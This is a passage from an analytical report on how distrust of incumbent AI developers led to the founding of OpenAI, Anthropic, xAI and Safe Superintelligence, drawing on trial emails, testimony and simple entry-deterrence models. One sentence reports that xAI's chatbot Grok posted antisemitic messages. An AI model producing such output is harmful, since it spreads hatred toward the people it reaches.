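The August meeting cannot have given Musk the idea of founding a rival, because he had agreed to a plan for one in June, but it could have affected whether he paid for it. In *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Field describes an October email in which Altman asked Musk for a donation. Musk replied, "Let's discuss governance. This is critical," and added that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. It was late November before he offered to cover whatever other donors did not. He put in $38 million in the first years, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, and by late 2017 he was complaining that he had not expected to supply 70% of the cash. If the August meeting had satisfied him, he might not have funded the lab, and Altman might have had only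 a few researchers in a spare building.

The safety board may instead have made Musk more determined, by showing him how far DeepMind had got. No released email records what he learned there, but he reacted similarly to a dinner with Hassabis before OpenAI's launch. Digitpatrox's *Google’s AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk’s head* quotes a later email in which he called the dinner "extremely alarming". In the same email, he compared DeepMind to a team playing in the Super Bowl and OpenAI to one in the Puppy Bowl.

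The dates weaken the claim that Musk got his plan from the meeting, but they strengthen the complaint about bad faith. By August, Musk had agreed in writing to help govern a competing lab. Unless he had told Hassabis, DeepMind was sharing its plans with someone it wrongly believed to be only an adviser. Any incumbent that invites its critics inside runs this risk, most of all with the critics who are most worth reassuring.

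### The launch and the counteroffers

On the morning of December 11, a few hours before OpenAI's public announcement, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make everyone on the team a large counteroffer the next day, and that it had been "literally cornering people" at NIPS, a leading AI conference. His information was second-hand, but Musk's later account of Sutskever's recruitment gives it some support. Sutskever changed his mind several times about leaving Google. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes Musk's 2025 deposition, where he said that Page, Hassabis and Google's other co-founder, Sergey Brin, "did everything they could to keep Ilya."

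OpenAI could resist such offers cheaply. Greg Brockman wrote in February 2016 that OpenAI had raised everyone's $175,000 salary by $100,000 the day after the launch and asked each person to promise to ignore all counteroffers. For a team of ten, the raises would cost $1 million a year, a thousandth of the $1 billion Musk had wanted to announce. Brockman also wrote that Facebook had verbally offered one recruit, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI's founding team received salaries of less than a quarter of that, plus some Y Combinator stock.

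OpenAI's early recruits seem to have accepted lower pay partly because they believed in the project. Altman told Musk that people were saying "bring on the deepmind offers", because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. Two years later Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool." An incumbent whose conduct researchers trust would remove that advantage and make a new lab more expensive to staff. Reassurance can do this without the show of strength that alarms frightened founders. Distrust may not explain all of the difference in pay, since researchers also like working with talented colleagues on an exciting project.

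### Hassabis's hope for a single project

Hassabis wanted the best AI developers to work together on one team, with no rival to hurry them. Mallaby writes that he imagined elite scientists in a secluded research centre, somewhat like the Manhattan Project. Altman had made the same comparison in his first email to Musk, but he and Hassabis differed over who would be in charge.

Musk thought a single project led by Hassabis was the danger. In November 2015 he suggested calling the new lab "Freemind" to contrast it with DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach." Three months later, in an email about hiring, he complained about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy" and wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress." Hassabis wanted a single project in order to avoid a careless race, but Musk expected that arrangement to end in a seizure of power. More evidence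 that DeepMind was careful would not have reassured Musk, because he feared what DeepMind would do if it succeeded.

Musk also distrusted Demis Hassabis personally. Brockman testified that the first thing he remembered Musk asking at a dinner about AI was, "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" According to Mallaby, Musk called Hassabis an evil genius and cited as evidence *Evil Genius*, a computer game Hassabis had once worked on. A board can limit what a chief executive does, but it is hard to see how governance could reassure someone who distrusts the executive on these grounds.

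On January 2, 2016, Musk received an email warning him that open-sourcing AI, which OpenAI's founders had been praising in interviews, was not a "panacea that will somehow magically solve the safety problem". The sender thought openness might even make the world more dangerous and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. The sender's name is blacked out in *OpenAI Email Archives*, but *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026), which reproduces the email from the trial record, names Hassabis. So does an index of the trial exhibits on Hugging Face.

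Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues within minutes. Sutskever replied that if safe AI proved harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. He wrote that OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to its goal, but that openness was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered, "Yup." OpenAI's leaders had privately accepted much of Hassabis's argument within a month of the launch, and in March Brockman drafted a reply to Wired magazine that included a similar reservation. They still disagreed with Hassabis about who should hold a technology that was too dangerous to publish.

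Later attempts at cooperation did not repair the relationship. In 2018, Brockman suggested the head of the Partnership on AI, a group set up to bring AI companies together, as a possible OpenAI director, but he remarked that Hassabis had created the group "to steal OpenAI's thunder." Once the labs were competing, even an effort to cooperate looked like a competitive move. Hoffman, by contrast, later pledged $1 billion to help DeepMind's founders leave Google, even though he had also attended the SpaceX meeting and funded OpenAI.

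### The fight for control of OpenAI

In 2017 OpenAI's leaders decided that donations would not pay for the computers they needed, and they began negotiating over a for-profit company. The questions they had asked about Google now applied to OpenAI. In August Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, told him that Brockman and Sutskever could accept him having nearly full control for two or three years, but insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk called this "very annoying" and wrote, "Please encourage them to go start a company."

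In September, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an ownership table that gave Musk 51.20% of the shares and each of the other three founders 11.01%. Musk wanted the right to appoint four directors, while the others would hold three seats. He expected the board to grow to about 16, which would leave him with a quarter of the votes, and he wrote that his initial control would "change quickly."

Musk's own rules made that promise weak. Adding a director would have required the consent of all but one of the existing directors. Once Musk had filled his four seats on a board of seven, his appointees would have had a majority and could have kept his share from falling to a quarter by blocking every newcomer.

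Sutskever and Brockman raised the same kind of objection on September 20. They told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that he might keep that control even if he sincerely intended to give it up. Musk had argued that their freedom to leave was their best protection. They replied that once the company was on track to build AGI, the company would matter more than any individual in it. By then, losing a few colleagues would hardly restrain him, which is the power shift problem. They added that they and Musk both feared an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis, so it made no sense to build a company in which Musk "could become a dictator if you chose to".

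Musk broke off the talks within ten minutes. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), written while the company was defending itself in court, adds that he had said he needed full control because he had been burned by not having it before, and that he had talked about his children controlling AGI. Altman testified to something similar, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). In Musk's favour, he had also written that if everyone else they had invited onto the board was against him, "we should probably lose." The emails show that he asked his colleagues to rely on his future restraint, though he had been unwilling to rely on Hassabis's, but they do not show that he wanted to be a dictator.

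The others did not fully trust Altman either. Sutskever and Brockman told him in the same letter that they did not understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. Altman told Zilis that he had lost a lot of trust in them. Six years later, Sutskever was one of the directors who dismissed Altman. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever testified he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year beforehand.

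By the end of 2017, OpenAI faced potential rivals from within. In November, Brockman listed options in his journal, the last of which was "us quitting and doing our own thing". Musk was pressing for a merger with Tesla, his car company, and seemed ready to build a competitor there if the merger did not happen. He left OpenAI's board in February 2018. In text messages that Field describes, Musk told Zilis that he would try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla, and that OpenAI had little chance of being a serious force if he focused on AI at Tesla.

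OpenAI writes that the 2017 negotiations ended because its leaders refused to give Musk full control, but that he left because he had decided it could not raise enough money. In November 2018, Musk gave much the same reason, writing that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's ability to find the resources to be an effective counterweight to Google. The problems of control and money were probably connected, since he was less willing to pay for a project he did not control, and the project looked less likely to succeed without his money. Musk did not found his own AI lab, xAI, until years later.

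### What the 2026 trial settled

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. After three weeks of testimony, nine jurors deliberated for two hours and rejected his claims, finding only that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the case. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

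The court therefore did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had promised Musk a charity, or whether they had broken such a promise. It also had no reason to decide whether DeepMind had deserved the founders' distrust, because neither DeepMind nor Google was a defendant. The trial did improve the historical record. The two sides agreed on a 56-paragraph statement of undisputed facts covering donations, board members and Microsoft's investments, and anyone can use the exhibits to compare what witnesses remembered with what they wrote at the time.

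Musk told the jury that OpenAI essentially came about because Page had called him a "specieist", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. The quarrel may well have hardened his view of Google. The New York Times interviewed two guests from Musk's 2015 birthday party for a history of the early AI labs, which the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023) reprinted. If the quarrel took place at that party, it came after Musk had agreed to Altman's plan, since his birthday is June 28. Musk also said in his deposition that his friendship with Page ended when Sutskever joined OpenAI, so by his own account the friendship continued after the insult.

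Musk and OpenAI both had reasons to slant their accounts. Musk's case depended on OpenAI having begun as a mission to protect humanity from Google, and OpenAI's defence was stronger if he had wanted control all along. Each account fits some of the emails.

### Why the founders went ahead

Better governance at Google might have prevented the founding of OpenAI. The council met only once, so it is a poor test of what stronger governance at DeepMind could have achieved. Altman and Musk clearly thought governance mattered, since they designed a good deal of it for their own lab. In October 2015 Altman proposed a safety board that would act as a "second key" before OpenAI released anything dangerous, and the November draft required the board's consent for any such release. But in the 2015 emails collected in *OpenAI Email Archives*, neither man suggests asking Google for a stronger council or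 names any change at DeepMind that would make a new lab unnecessary.

A wish for control explains some of what Musk did. He tried to buy DeepMind before it had a safety council, so disappointment with the council can't have been his reason, and Mallaby concludes that Musk would rather nobody built AI than have someone else build it. A wish for control explains less of his behavior in 2015, when he agreed to be one of five people in charge and paid for a nonprofit in which he owned no shares. He made his demands for control in 2017, after he had supplied most of the money, so they are weak evidence of what he wanted two years earlier. Concern for safety and a wish for control are also hard to separate in someone who thinks nobody else is fit to control AGI, because that person will seek control for the sake of safety.

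Somebody would probably also have challenged DeepMind whatever it did. Facebook already had an AI lab and had bid for DeepMind, and Altman treated the arrival of AI as inevitable in his first email. But OpenAI's founding differed from a challenge by Facebook because it relied on Musk's money and on researchers who accepted less pay to be on the right side. Distrust of Google helped OpenAI get both. Without that distrust, a well-staffed nonprofit would not have been founded in December 2015.

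The evidence suggests that the founders had different motives. Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first and seems to have had no particular objection to DeepMind's safety work. Musk distrusted Page and Hassabis, and trusted himself more than anyone else. Sutskever was undecided about joining until the last day, and later wrote that he shared the fear of a dictatorship under Hassabis.

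Their fear may also have been too strong. In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, explaining that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That rule can be sensible for a company already in a race, but it is a bad way to decide whether to start one, because it makes every leader look more dangerous than the evidence suggests. Joseph Rotblat made a similar mistake about the German bomb.

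### What DeepMind could have offered

Altman objected to Google itself, so an offer to him would have had to cover the whole company, including its second AI lab, Google Brain, where Sutskever worked. In 2017 Sutskever estimated that Brain had around 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, and that DeepMind had rented 5,000 of them for AlphaGo, its Go-playing program. Even a perfect safety board at DeepMind would have left most of those chips under Google's ordinary management. To meet Altman's objection, Google would have had to put all its work towards AGI under a body it did not control and promise that the results would not belong only to its shareholders.

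Musk would probably have wanted more than that. In 2017 he called a quarter of the votes his "min comfort level". One seat on the nine-seat board that DeepMind's founders later sought in Project Mario would have given him 11%. He would have needed three seats to reach a quarter, which was as many as Google would have had and all of those reserved for outsiders. He asked for a quarter while negotiating over a company he expected to fund, so he might have settled for less at DeepMind. But Google refused to share control even with the people who ran DeepMind, and it was very unlikely to give a quarter of the votes to a man who had just lost the bidding for the lab.

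Hassabis could have sold DeepMind to Musk instead of Google in 2014. That would have kept Musk from founding a rival, but Google would still have had Google Brain, and Altman would still have had the same reason to want a competitor to Google. It would also have given Musk control of a leading AI lab, a prospect that alarmed Sutskever and Brockman in 2017.

Sutskever was the most promising person to reassure. Musk called him the most crucial recruit, and on the morning of the launch was still asking whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes". Google tried hard to keep him, but he left. A binding limit on what Hassabis and Google could do with AGI would have addressed a fear Sutskever later put in writing, and might have persuaded other researchers not to give up higher pay to join OpenAI. Google would have had to offer it before OpenAI launched on December 11, 2015. Altman and Musk might still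 have launched OpenAI, but without the researcher they most wanted and with a weaker claim to the moral high ground.

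## Later labs founded out of distrust

Five years after OpenAI was founded out of distrust of Google, a group of OpenAI staff who distrusted the company left to found a rival lab. This time, OpenAI's leaders knew who was thinking of leaving and what they wanted.

### Anthropic

In late 2020, Dario Amodei, who ran research at OpenAI, was preparing to leave with six colleagues, and Sam Altman went to his house to ask him to stay. According to a 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation that To Vima republished, Amodei replied that he would accept nothing less than reporting directly to the board and could not work with Greg Brockman. Kevin Roose interviewed more than 150 people for another account, which The Atlantic published in September 2026. According to 龙's summary of that account in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, Amodei also wanted the safety team to have a veto over new products.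 Under oath in 2025, Ilya Sutskever discussed Amodei's wish to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and said his overall sense was that the conditions were unfair.

OpenAI could have granted a veto or a direct line to the board without dismissing anyone, but by then it was probably too late. Roose reports that Amodei expected a refusal and hoped the demand would push Altman into a compromise. The seven had a private Slack channel named "BATNA", a negotiators' term for the best alternative to a deal. They were already discussing which researchers to take, where to find money and how many chips they would need, according to 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026).

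The group also knew OpenAI's governance unusually well. Amodei's sister Daniela, another of the seven, was married to Holden Karnofsky, who had been on OpenAI's board. A nonprofit board with a relative on it did not reassure them, because they doubted that OpenAI's leaders told the truth. In a Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei said there had been disagreements about safety, "but that alone is not sufficient to leave." He said that dishonesty and the feeling that people's values were not what they claimed made it hard to stay.

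Some of Amodei's complaints concerned assurances from Altman. In early 2018 Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Altman promised, but he had also told the two men that they could fire him if he did badly, as Amodei soon learned. The following year, during talks about Microsoft's first investment, Amodei wanted to ensure that Microsoft could not block a sale of OpenAI. A sale was the most likely way for OpenAI to keep its promise to assist a safer project. Altman told him that Microsoft had refused. Amodei believed that Altman had given in to get the deal, or had never asked.

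These are mostly Amodei's impressions, and OpenAI disputes part of the story. Both 2026 accounts describe a 2017 plan to raise money by selling governments rights to future AGI, which horrified Amodei. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but never considered selling AGI to any country.

Someone who thinks a chief executive is dishonest will discount whatever he offers. Suppose an employee's credence in serious harm is 0.40, above the earlier rule's threshold of 0.30, and a safety veto that was sure to last would lower it to 0.10. If the employee sees only a 30% chance that the chief executive will respect the veto, credence falls to 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.40, or 0.31, and the employee still leaves. If the employee puts that chance at 50%, credence falls to 0.25, and the employee stays. Reporting to the board might have helped Amodei more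 than the veto would, because he would have depended less on Altman's word.

Altman's 2018 promise worked for a time. Amodei had considered quitting over the plan to sell AGI, but he stayed for almost three more years and led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. This is one of very few documented cases in which reassurance delayed the founding of a rival.

Power and credit mattered too. Amodei was angry in 2018 when he learned that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. He and Daniela also fought to keep Brockman off the language-model project. Fortune writes that the founders left partly because they thought OpenAI focused too much on commercial products, but Amodei has said he did not oppose selling AI and had helped commercialize GPT-3. In a memo during his last weeks at OpenAI, he distinguished companies that sell products from companies that work for the public good,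 and recommended a mix of 25% market and 75% public good.

His public explanation became blunter over the years. Fortune (2023) introduced an interview with him by saying he had quit to build a more trusted model. By 2026 he was calling his former colleagues dishonest. The exit agreement, which the negotiators nicknamed "the divorce", may explain some of the difference, because both sides promised not to disparage each other. It also let the founders take some internal research documents, and recruit from OpenAI for several weeks in return for a year without poaching. OpenAI therefore made it easier to start a rival, which in Bain's terms meant accommodating entry it could no longer deter.

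Anthropic soon outgrew its founders' plans. In 2021 Amodei imagined a lab of about 50 people and thought AGI would cost about $10 billion to build. Anthropic now employs thousands, and it spent nearly that much on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Singh recounts in *Anthropic* that the company held Claude back in 2022 for fear of starting a race, and OpenAI released ChatGPT first. The restraint may not have slowed anyone. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out partly because of a rumour that Anthropic was building a chatbot.

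Amodei told Bloomberg that cutting off customers in China cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars, a significant share of its revenue at the time. He also said that Anthropic's actions lower the risk of civilizational collapse more than they raise it. According to Roose, OpenAI employees privately describe the Amodeis as power-hungry and say they warn about AI while speeding up the race. The safety movement that helped build Anthropic is also divided. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) describes an acrimonious split between the movement and the company. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with bold stands and a relatively strong safety culture, but considers that culture still inadequate.

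### The attempt to merge OpenAI and Anthropic

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman from the board. They were the two people Amodei most distrusted. Within a day or two, the remaining directors were discussing a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge.

Accounts differ on who suggested the merger. Palazzolo, in *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*, cites a person with direct knowledge who said that OpenAI's board made the approach while trying to persuade Amodei to replace Altman, and that Amodei quickly declined the job. Sutskever, one of the directors, testified in 2025 that he did not know which side had contacted the other. He remembered a call in which Anthropic's leaders were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, after which the talks ended. Marketing AI Institute thinks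 these obstacles were probably the two companies' agreements with their investors. Sutskever also testified that he was very unhappy about the proposal, while the other directors seemed much more supportive, Helen Toner most of all. Toner publicly disputed his testimony, according to Marketing AI Institute.

Sutskever was recalling a short call from almost two years earlier about a merger he had opposed, so the details are uncertain, but all the accounts agree that the merger idea failed within days. In 2020, OpenAI would have had to persuade seven employees to stay. Three years later, those seven had their own staff and had raised billions from companies including Google and Amazon, so they could not simply rejoin OpenAI even if they no longer distrusted its leaders.

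A merger between OpenAI and Anthropic might not have reduced the number of labs, because Altman might have built a new competitor inside Microsoft. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow him there even without a merger, and the prospect of working for Amodei would probably not have changed their minds.

### xAI

Musk founded xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI, which he had helped to found. According to R&D World, Musk testified that he had lost trust in Altman by late 2022. Microsoft's reported $10 billion investment in January 2023 was his "tipping point" because it convinced him that Altman and Brockman were "stealing the charity."

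At that time, OpenAI's nonprofit still controlled its business and the company capped its investors' profits, but neither safeguard gave Musk any say. He had been off the board for five years and could influence OpenAI only by persuading its leaders, suing them or competing with them, all of which he eventually tried.

In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. He incorporated xAI the same month. At the 2026 trial, he said he had signed because "it seemed like a good idea." The dates are consistent with two explanations. One is that he wanted a pause to hold OpenAI back while he hired staff and bought chips. The other is that he supported a pause but did not expect one. When he launched xAI in July, he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could but did not think it was realistic. People who believe a pause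 is unrealistic see little extra danger in one more competitor, as Altman apparently did in 2015.

Musk also thought OpenAI was training its models to be politically correct, and he promised a "maximum truth-seeking" alternative. OpenAI's efforts to stop its models from producing offensive answers may have reassured other people, but they gave Musk another reason to compete.

Musk's own lab, xAI, has done little to reassure anyone. In July 2025, it apologized after its chatbot, Grok, posted antisemitic messages. That week, xAI released Grok 4 without the kind of safety report that OpenAI and Anthropic usually publish, and researchers at both companies criticized it. Musk admitted at the trial that xAI had partly trained Grok on the output of OpenAI's models. He ranked Anthropic first among AI providers, followed by OpenAI and Google, with xAI behind them.

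In February 2026 Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI, and he called Anthropic "evil". Three months later SpaceX agreed to let Anthropic use all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 chips that xAI had built to compete. The deal gave SpaceX a large customer, so it does not show that Musk had come to trust Anthropic, but it suggests that his distrust would not stop him from helping the company for enough money.

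Better governance at OpenAI probably would not have prevented the founding of xAI. Musk had demanded control of OpenAI in 2017 and had enough money to start a lab himself. Keeping the nonprofit structure would have weakened his public case against OpenAI, but by 2023 the large market for chatbots was another reason to start a lab.

### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever distrusted Altman but left OpenAI only after failing to remove him. In 2023 he sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and he thought they should dismiss Altman. After Altman was dismissed and then returned, Sutskever stayed until May 2024. The next month he announced Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe AI far more capable than people, which the founders said would protect its safety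 work from short-term commercial pressure.

OpenAI had given Sutskever a more specific assurance than most potential entrants get. In July 2023 it promised to dedicate, over four years, a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team that he and Jan Leike would lead. The team would work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that share. No one outside OpenAI could check how much computing power the team received each month or demand the rest.

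When asked under oath why he left OpenAI, Sutskever said that he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. He did not mention the computing power or Altman's honesty. His explanation may be true, since many scientists leave to pursue an idea. But he also had some reason to avoid criticizing OpenAI, because he still owned a stake in it that had risen in value since he left, and he thought it was probably paying his lawyers.

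Sutskever's testimony also suggests that his distrust rested partly on hearsay, even though he was a co-founder and director of OpenAI. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the company's chief technology officer, and he had not spoken to several of the people whose treatment it described. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" in such matters. A trusted investigator inside OpenAI might have confirmed some of the accusations and disproved others before the board acted on them.

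Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion within three months of its launch, and investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025, although it had no product. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually so the world could prepare. The company had not released a model by then, so it was hard to tell whether it had reached the frontier. But it had kept its promise not to sell products, a promise Anthropic's founders never made.

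### Labs founded in 2025 and 2026

Distrust is less evident in more recent foundings. Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. She said its purpose was to make AI easier for people to understand and adapt, and did not present it as a response to OpenAI's conduct. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined her after about six months at Anthropic. In January 2026 two of the new lab's co-founders returned to OpenAI, so they probably did not think it too dangerous to work for.

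Yann LeCun left Meta to start a company because he thinks language models are the wrong route to general intelligence. Other new labs from this period include Mirendil, founded by two former Anthropic researchers, and Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop. Some of these founders may have private doubts about their former employers, but none of the new labs has a founding story as clearly about distrust as Anthropic's or xAI's.

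### Leaving without founding a rival

Most people who distrust an AI lab do not found another one, and some join a lab they trust more. Leike resigned in the same week as Sutskever, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" at OpenAI, and went to Anthropic within the month. Schulman followed him in August 2024. Durk Kingma, who had left OpenAI in 2018, joined in October. A lab with a good reputation can therefore prevent the founding of some new labs that distrust of another lab would otherwise provoke. Anthropic may have done this, although it was itself a new rival.

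Others founded organizations that do not compete with the labs. Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on aligning language models, left in early 2021 and started the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems honest and safe. Its evaluation team later became METR. Christiano did not publicly accuse OpenAI of anything, so his case is better evidence of what a departing researcher can do than of distrust. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, launched LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million to develop AI that explains the world without acting in it. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend that much on computing in less than seven hours. People are still founding small research groups, such as Sequent Research in June 2026.

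A third group resigns in public. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had quit within days of each other in February. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) noted that the resignation drew public attention.

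David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit a few weeks later. In an essay about his departure, quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), he called his former colleagues smart and hard-working but wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this was no longer good enough. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research systems and working more with outside testers. That same week it had cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed its safety tests.

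In his October 8 essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio urged safety-minded staff to quit. If many of them did, outsiders would learn how little confidence insiders had, and the labs would lose skilled people. But a lab would also lose those most likely to object to a reckless decision. In the earlier example of 100 people working on a secret project, the chance that somebody would expose it was 63%. If half of them left, the chance would fall to 39%, and it would fall further if those who left were the most willing to speak up. The lab would then deserve less trust, and more people who might found a rival would be free to do so.

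### What separated founders from the rest

The table compares three people who founded competitors with three who did not.

| Who left | Main complaint | Money and colleagues | Other labs | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei, 2020 | OpenAI's leaders were dishonest | Six co-founders, then $124 million | Had considered joining DeepMind | Founded Anthropic |
| Musk, on OpenAI's board until 2018 | OpenAI's leaders were stealing a charity | His own fortune | Trusted none | Founded xAI |
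| Sutskever, 2024 | OpenAI's chief executive lied | Two co-founders, then $1 billion | Had opposed merging with Anthropic | Founded Safe Superintelligence |
| Leike, 2024 | OpenAI put products before safety | None announced | Trusted Anthropic enough to join it | Changed labs |
| Coxon, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI were irresponsible | None announced | Trusted neither | Resigned in public |
| Robinson, 2026 | OpenAI took too little care | None announced | Praised none | Resigned in public |

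Money explains part of the difference. Anthropic's first $124 million would pay for little more than a day of its computing now, so a group like Amodei's would find it much harder to reach the frontier today. Yet investors gave Mirendil's two founders $200 million in 2026, and Dean's team raised far more. Someone with Coxon's views would have a harder time raising money, because few investors want to fund a lab that plans to go slowly. Sutskever raised money for a lab somewhat like that, but he had helped invent much of the field.

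Anthropic's share listing may give more of its staff the means to leave and start rival labs. The co-founders' stakes were each worth more than $20 billion at the close of the first day of trading, according to 钛媒体's *硅谷最昂贵的一场分手* (2026). Other employees own much less, but those who can sell their shares no longer need to stay for them, and a few could put substantial money into a new lab.

Trusting another lab seems to make people less likely to found their own, but it does not always stop them. Leike and Sutskever led the same team and left OpenAI at the same time. Leike joined Anthropic, while Sutskever had not wanted OpenAI to merge with it. Amodei says he trusts Demis Hassabis, whom he has known for 15 years, and he considered moving to DeepMind in 2019, but Jared Kaplan, a physicist at OpenAI, suggested that the safety-minded staff start their own company instead. Someone who leaves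 alone will probably join an existing lab, but a team that wants to keep its plans and its leader has to found a new one.

The type of complaint may matter more. All three founders accused particular leaders of dishonesty, while the other three mostly objected to carelessness. This is to be expected, because founding a rival does little to prevent an accident at the old lab. Someone who fears an accident gains more by warning the public or improving a lab from inside. Robinson looked outside the industry for help, writing that the companies "don't know how – but other people do". Six people are far too few to establish a pattern, though, and the two complaints often overlap. Founders also have a reason to stress their rivals' dishonesty, because complaining of carelessness would raise the question of why adding another lab to the race would make anything safer.

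### What a record of foundings can prove

Suppose 20 senior researchers come to distrust their lab, and 15 of them stay because its governance improves. The other five leave and start rival labs. A historian who studied only those five would miss the 15 who stayed and conclude that better governance had failed every time. Amodei's decision to stay in 2018, for example, became public only because he later left.

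The three later cases are also not fully independent, because the founders of Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence all distrusted OpenAI, and Sam Altman in particular. Musk and Sutskever had also helped to found OpenAI, so the same few people were involved repeatedly. These cases may show that AI labs generally struggle to reassure others, or only that OpenAI did. Many researchers have left Google to start companies since 2015, but Google's safety record was not the main reason for founding any of the well-known ones.

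Every account of the founders' motives also comes from someone with something to gain. Amodei competes with OpenAI for customers, Musk sued it, and Sutskever owns part of it. OpenAI benefits if people believe that its critics wanted power. Emails and testimony help, but they record quarrels in more detail than ordinary ambitions, which people rarely write down.

Labs founded without a safety motive give some idea of how many would have appeared anyway. Of the eight Google researchers who published the design behind modern language models in 2017, at least six left to found AI companies, and none of those companies is known as a protest against Google's safety practices. Mistral, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek all began in 2023, the same year as xAI. Mistral's founders argued against leaving AI to a few closed companies, a concern that openness would address but better safety governance would not.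 Moonshot AI and DeepSeek are Chinese, and an American lab's charter could hardly have affected their founders' plans.

Reassurance could therefore have prevented only a minority of the labs founded since 2015, but that minority includes OpenAI and Anthropic, which Musk ranked first and second. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the boom in generative AI might have come more slowly without their rivalry. If Altman had persuaded Amodei to stay in 2020, the people who built GPT-3 would have built its successor at OpenAI. There would have been one fewer frontier lab, and OpenAI would have had a longer lead over the others.

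## Sharing technology, control or profits with potential rivals

By the time Altman asked Amodei to stay at OpenAI in 2020, Amodei had stopped believing Altman's promises. Even a developer that nobody believes can give a potential rival money, access to its technology or a board seat, and take it away if they found a competing lab. This requires less trust than a promise about AGI, because the potential rival can check each month whether they still have what they were given.

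In the earlier entry rule, the value of such an offer counts alongside the cost and the added danger as a reason to stay out. An entrant with a 0.40 credence in serious harm from the incumbent founded a lab because 20 × 0.40 + 2 is more than 8. An offer worth 2 would keep this person out, while someone with a credence of 0.70 would need an offer worth 8. But an incumbent that does serious harm will probably also stop paying. If the offer has value only when the incumbent behaves well, it has to be worth about 3.3 at a credence of 0.40 and about 27 at 0.70. Money is therefore least effective with the people who most fear the incumbent. A share of control can work better because it may also lower their credence in harm.

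### Licensing a rival so that it stops inventing

Gallini (1984), in *Deterrence by market sharing*, showed why a firm might license its technology to a competitor before the competitor starts its own research. A competitor that already earns money using the licensed technology gains less by inventing something better.

In an invented example, an incumbent's market is worth 10. A rival can spend 2 on research that has an even chance of producing a better product. If the research succeeds, the rival earns 8 and the incumbent 1. If it fails, the rival earns nothing and the incumbent keeps 10. The rival expects to gain 0.5 × 8 − 2 = 2, so it goes ahead, and the incumbent's expected earnings fall to 5.5.

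A licence that gives the rival 3 would not stop it from doing its own research, because it could accept the licence and do the research anyway, for an expected 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 − 2 = 3.5. The rival gives up research only if its share is at least 4. If the two firms can still earn 10 between them, the incumbent then keeps 6, slightly more than the 5.5 it could expect without a deal. If the licence ended as soon as the rival began its own research, any share above 2 would be enough, and the incumbent could keep almost 8.

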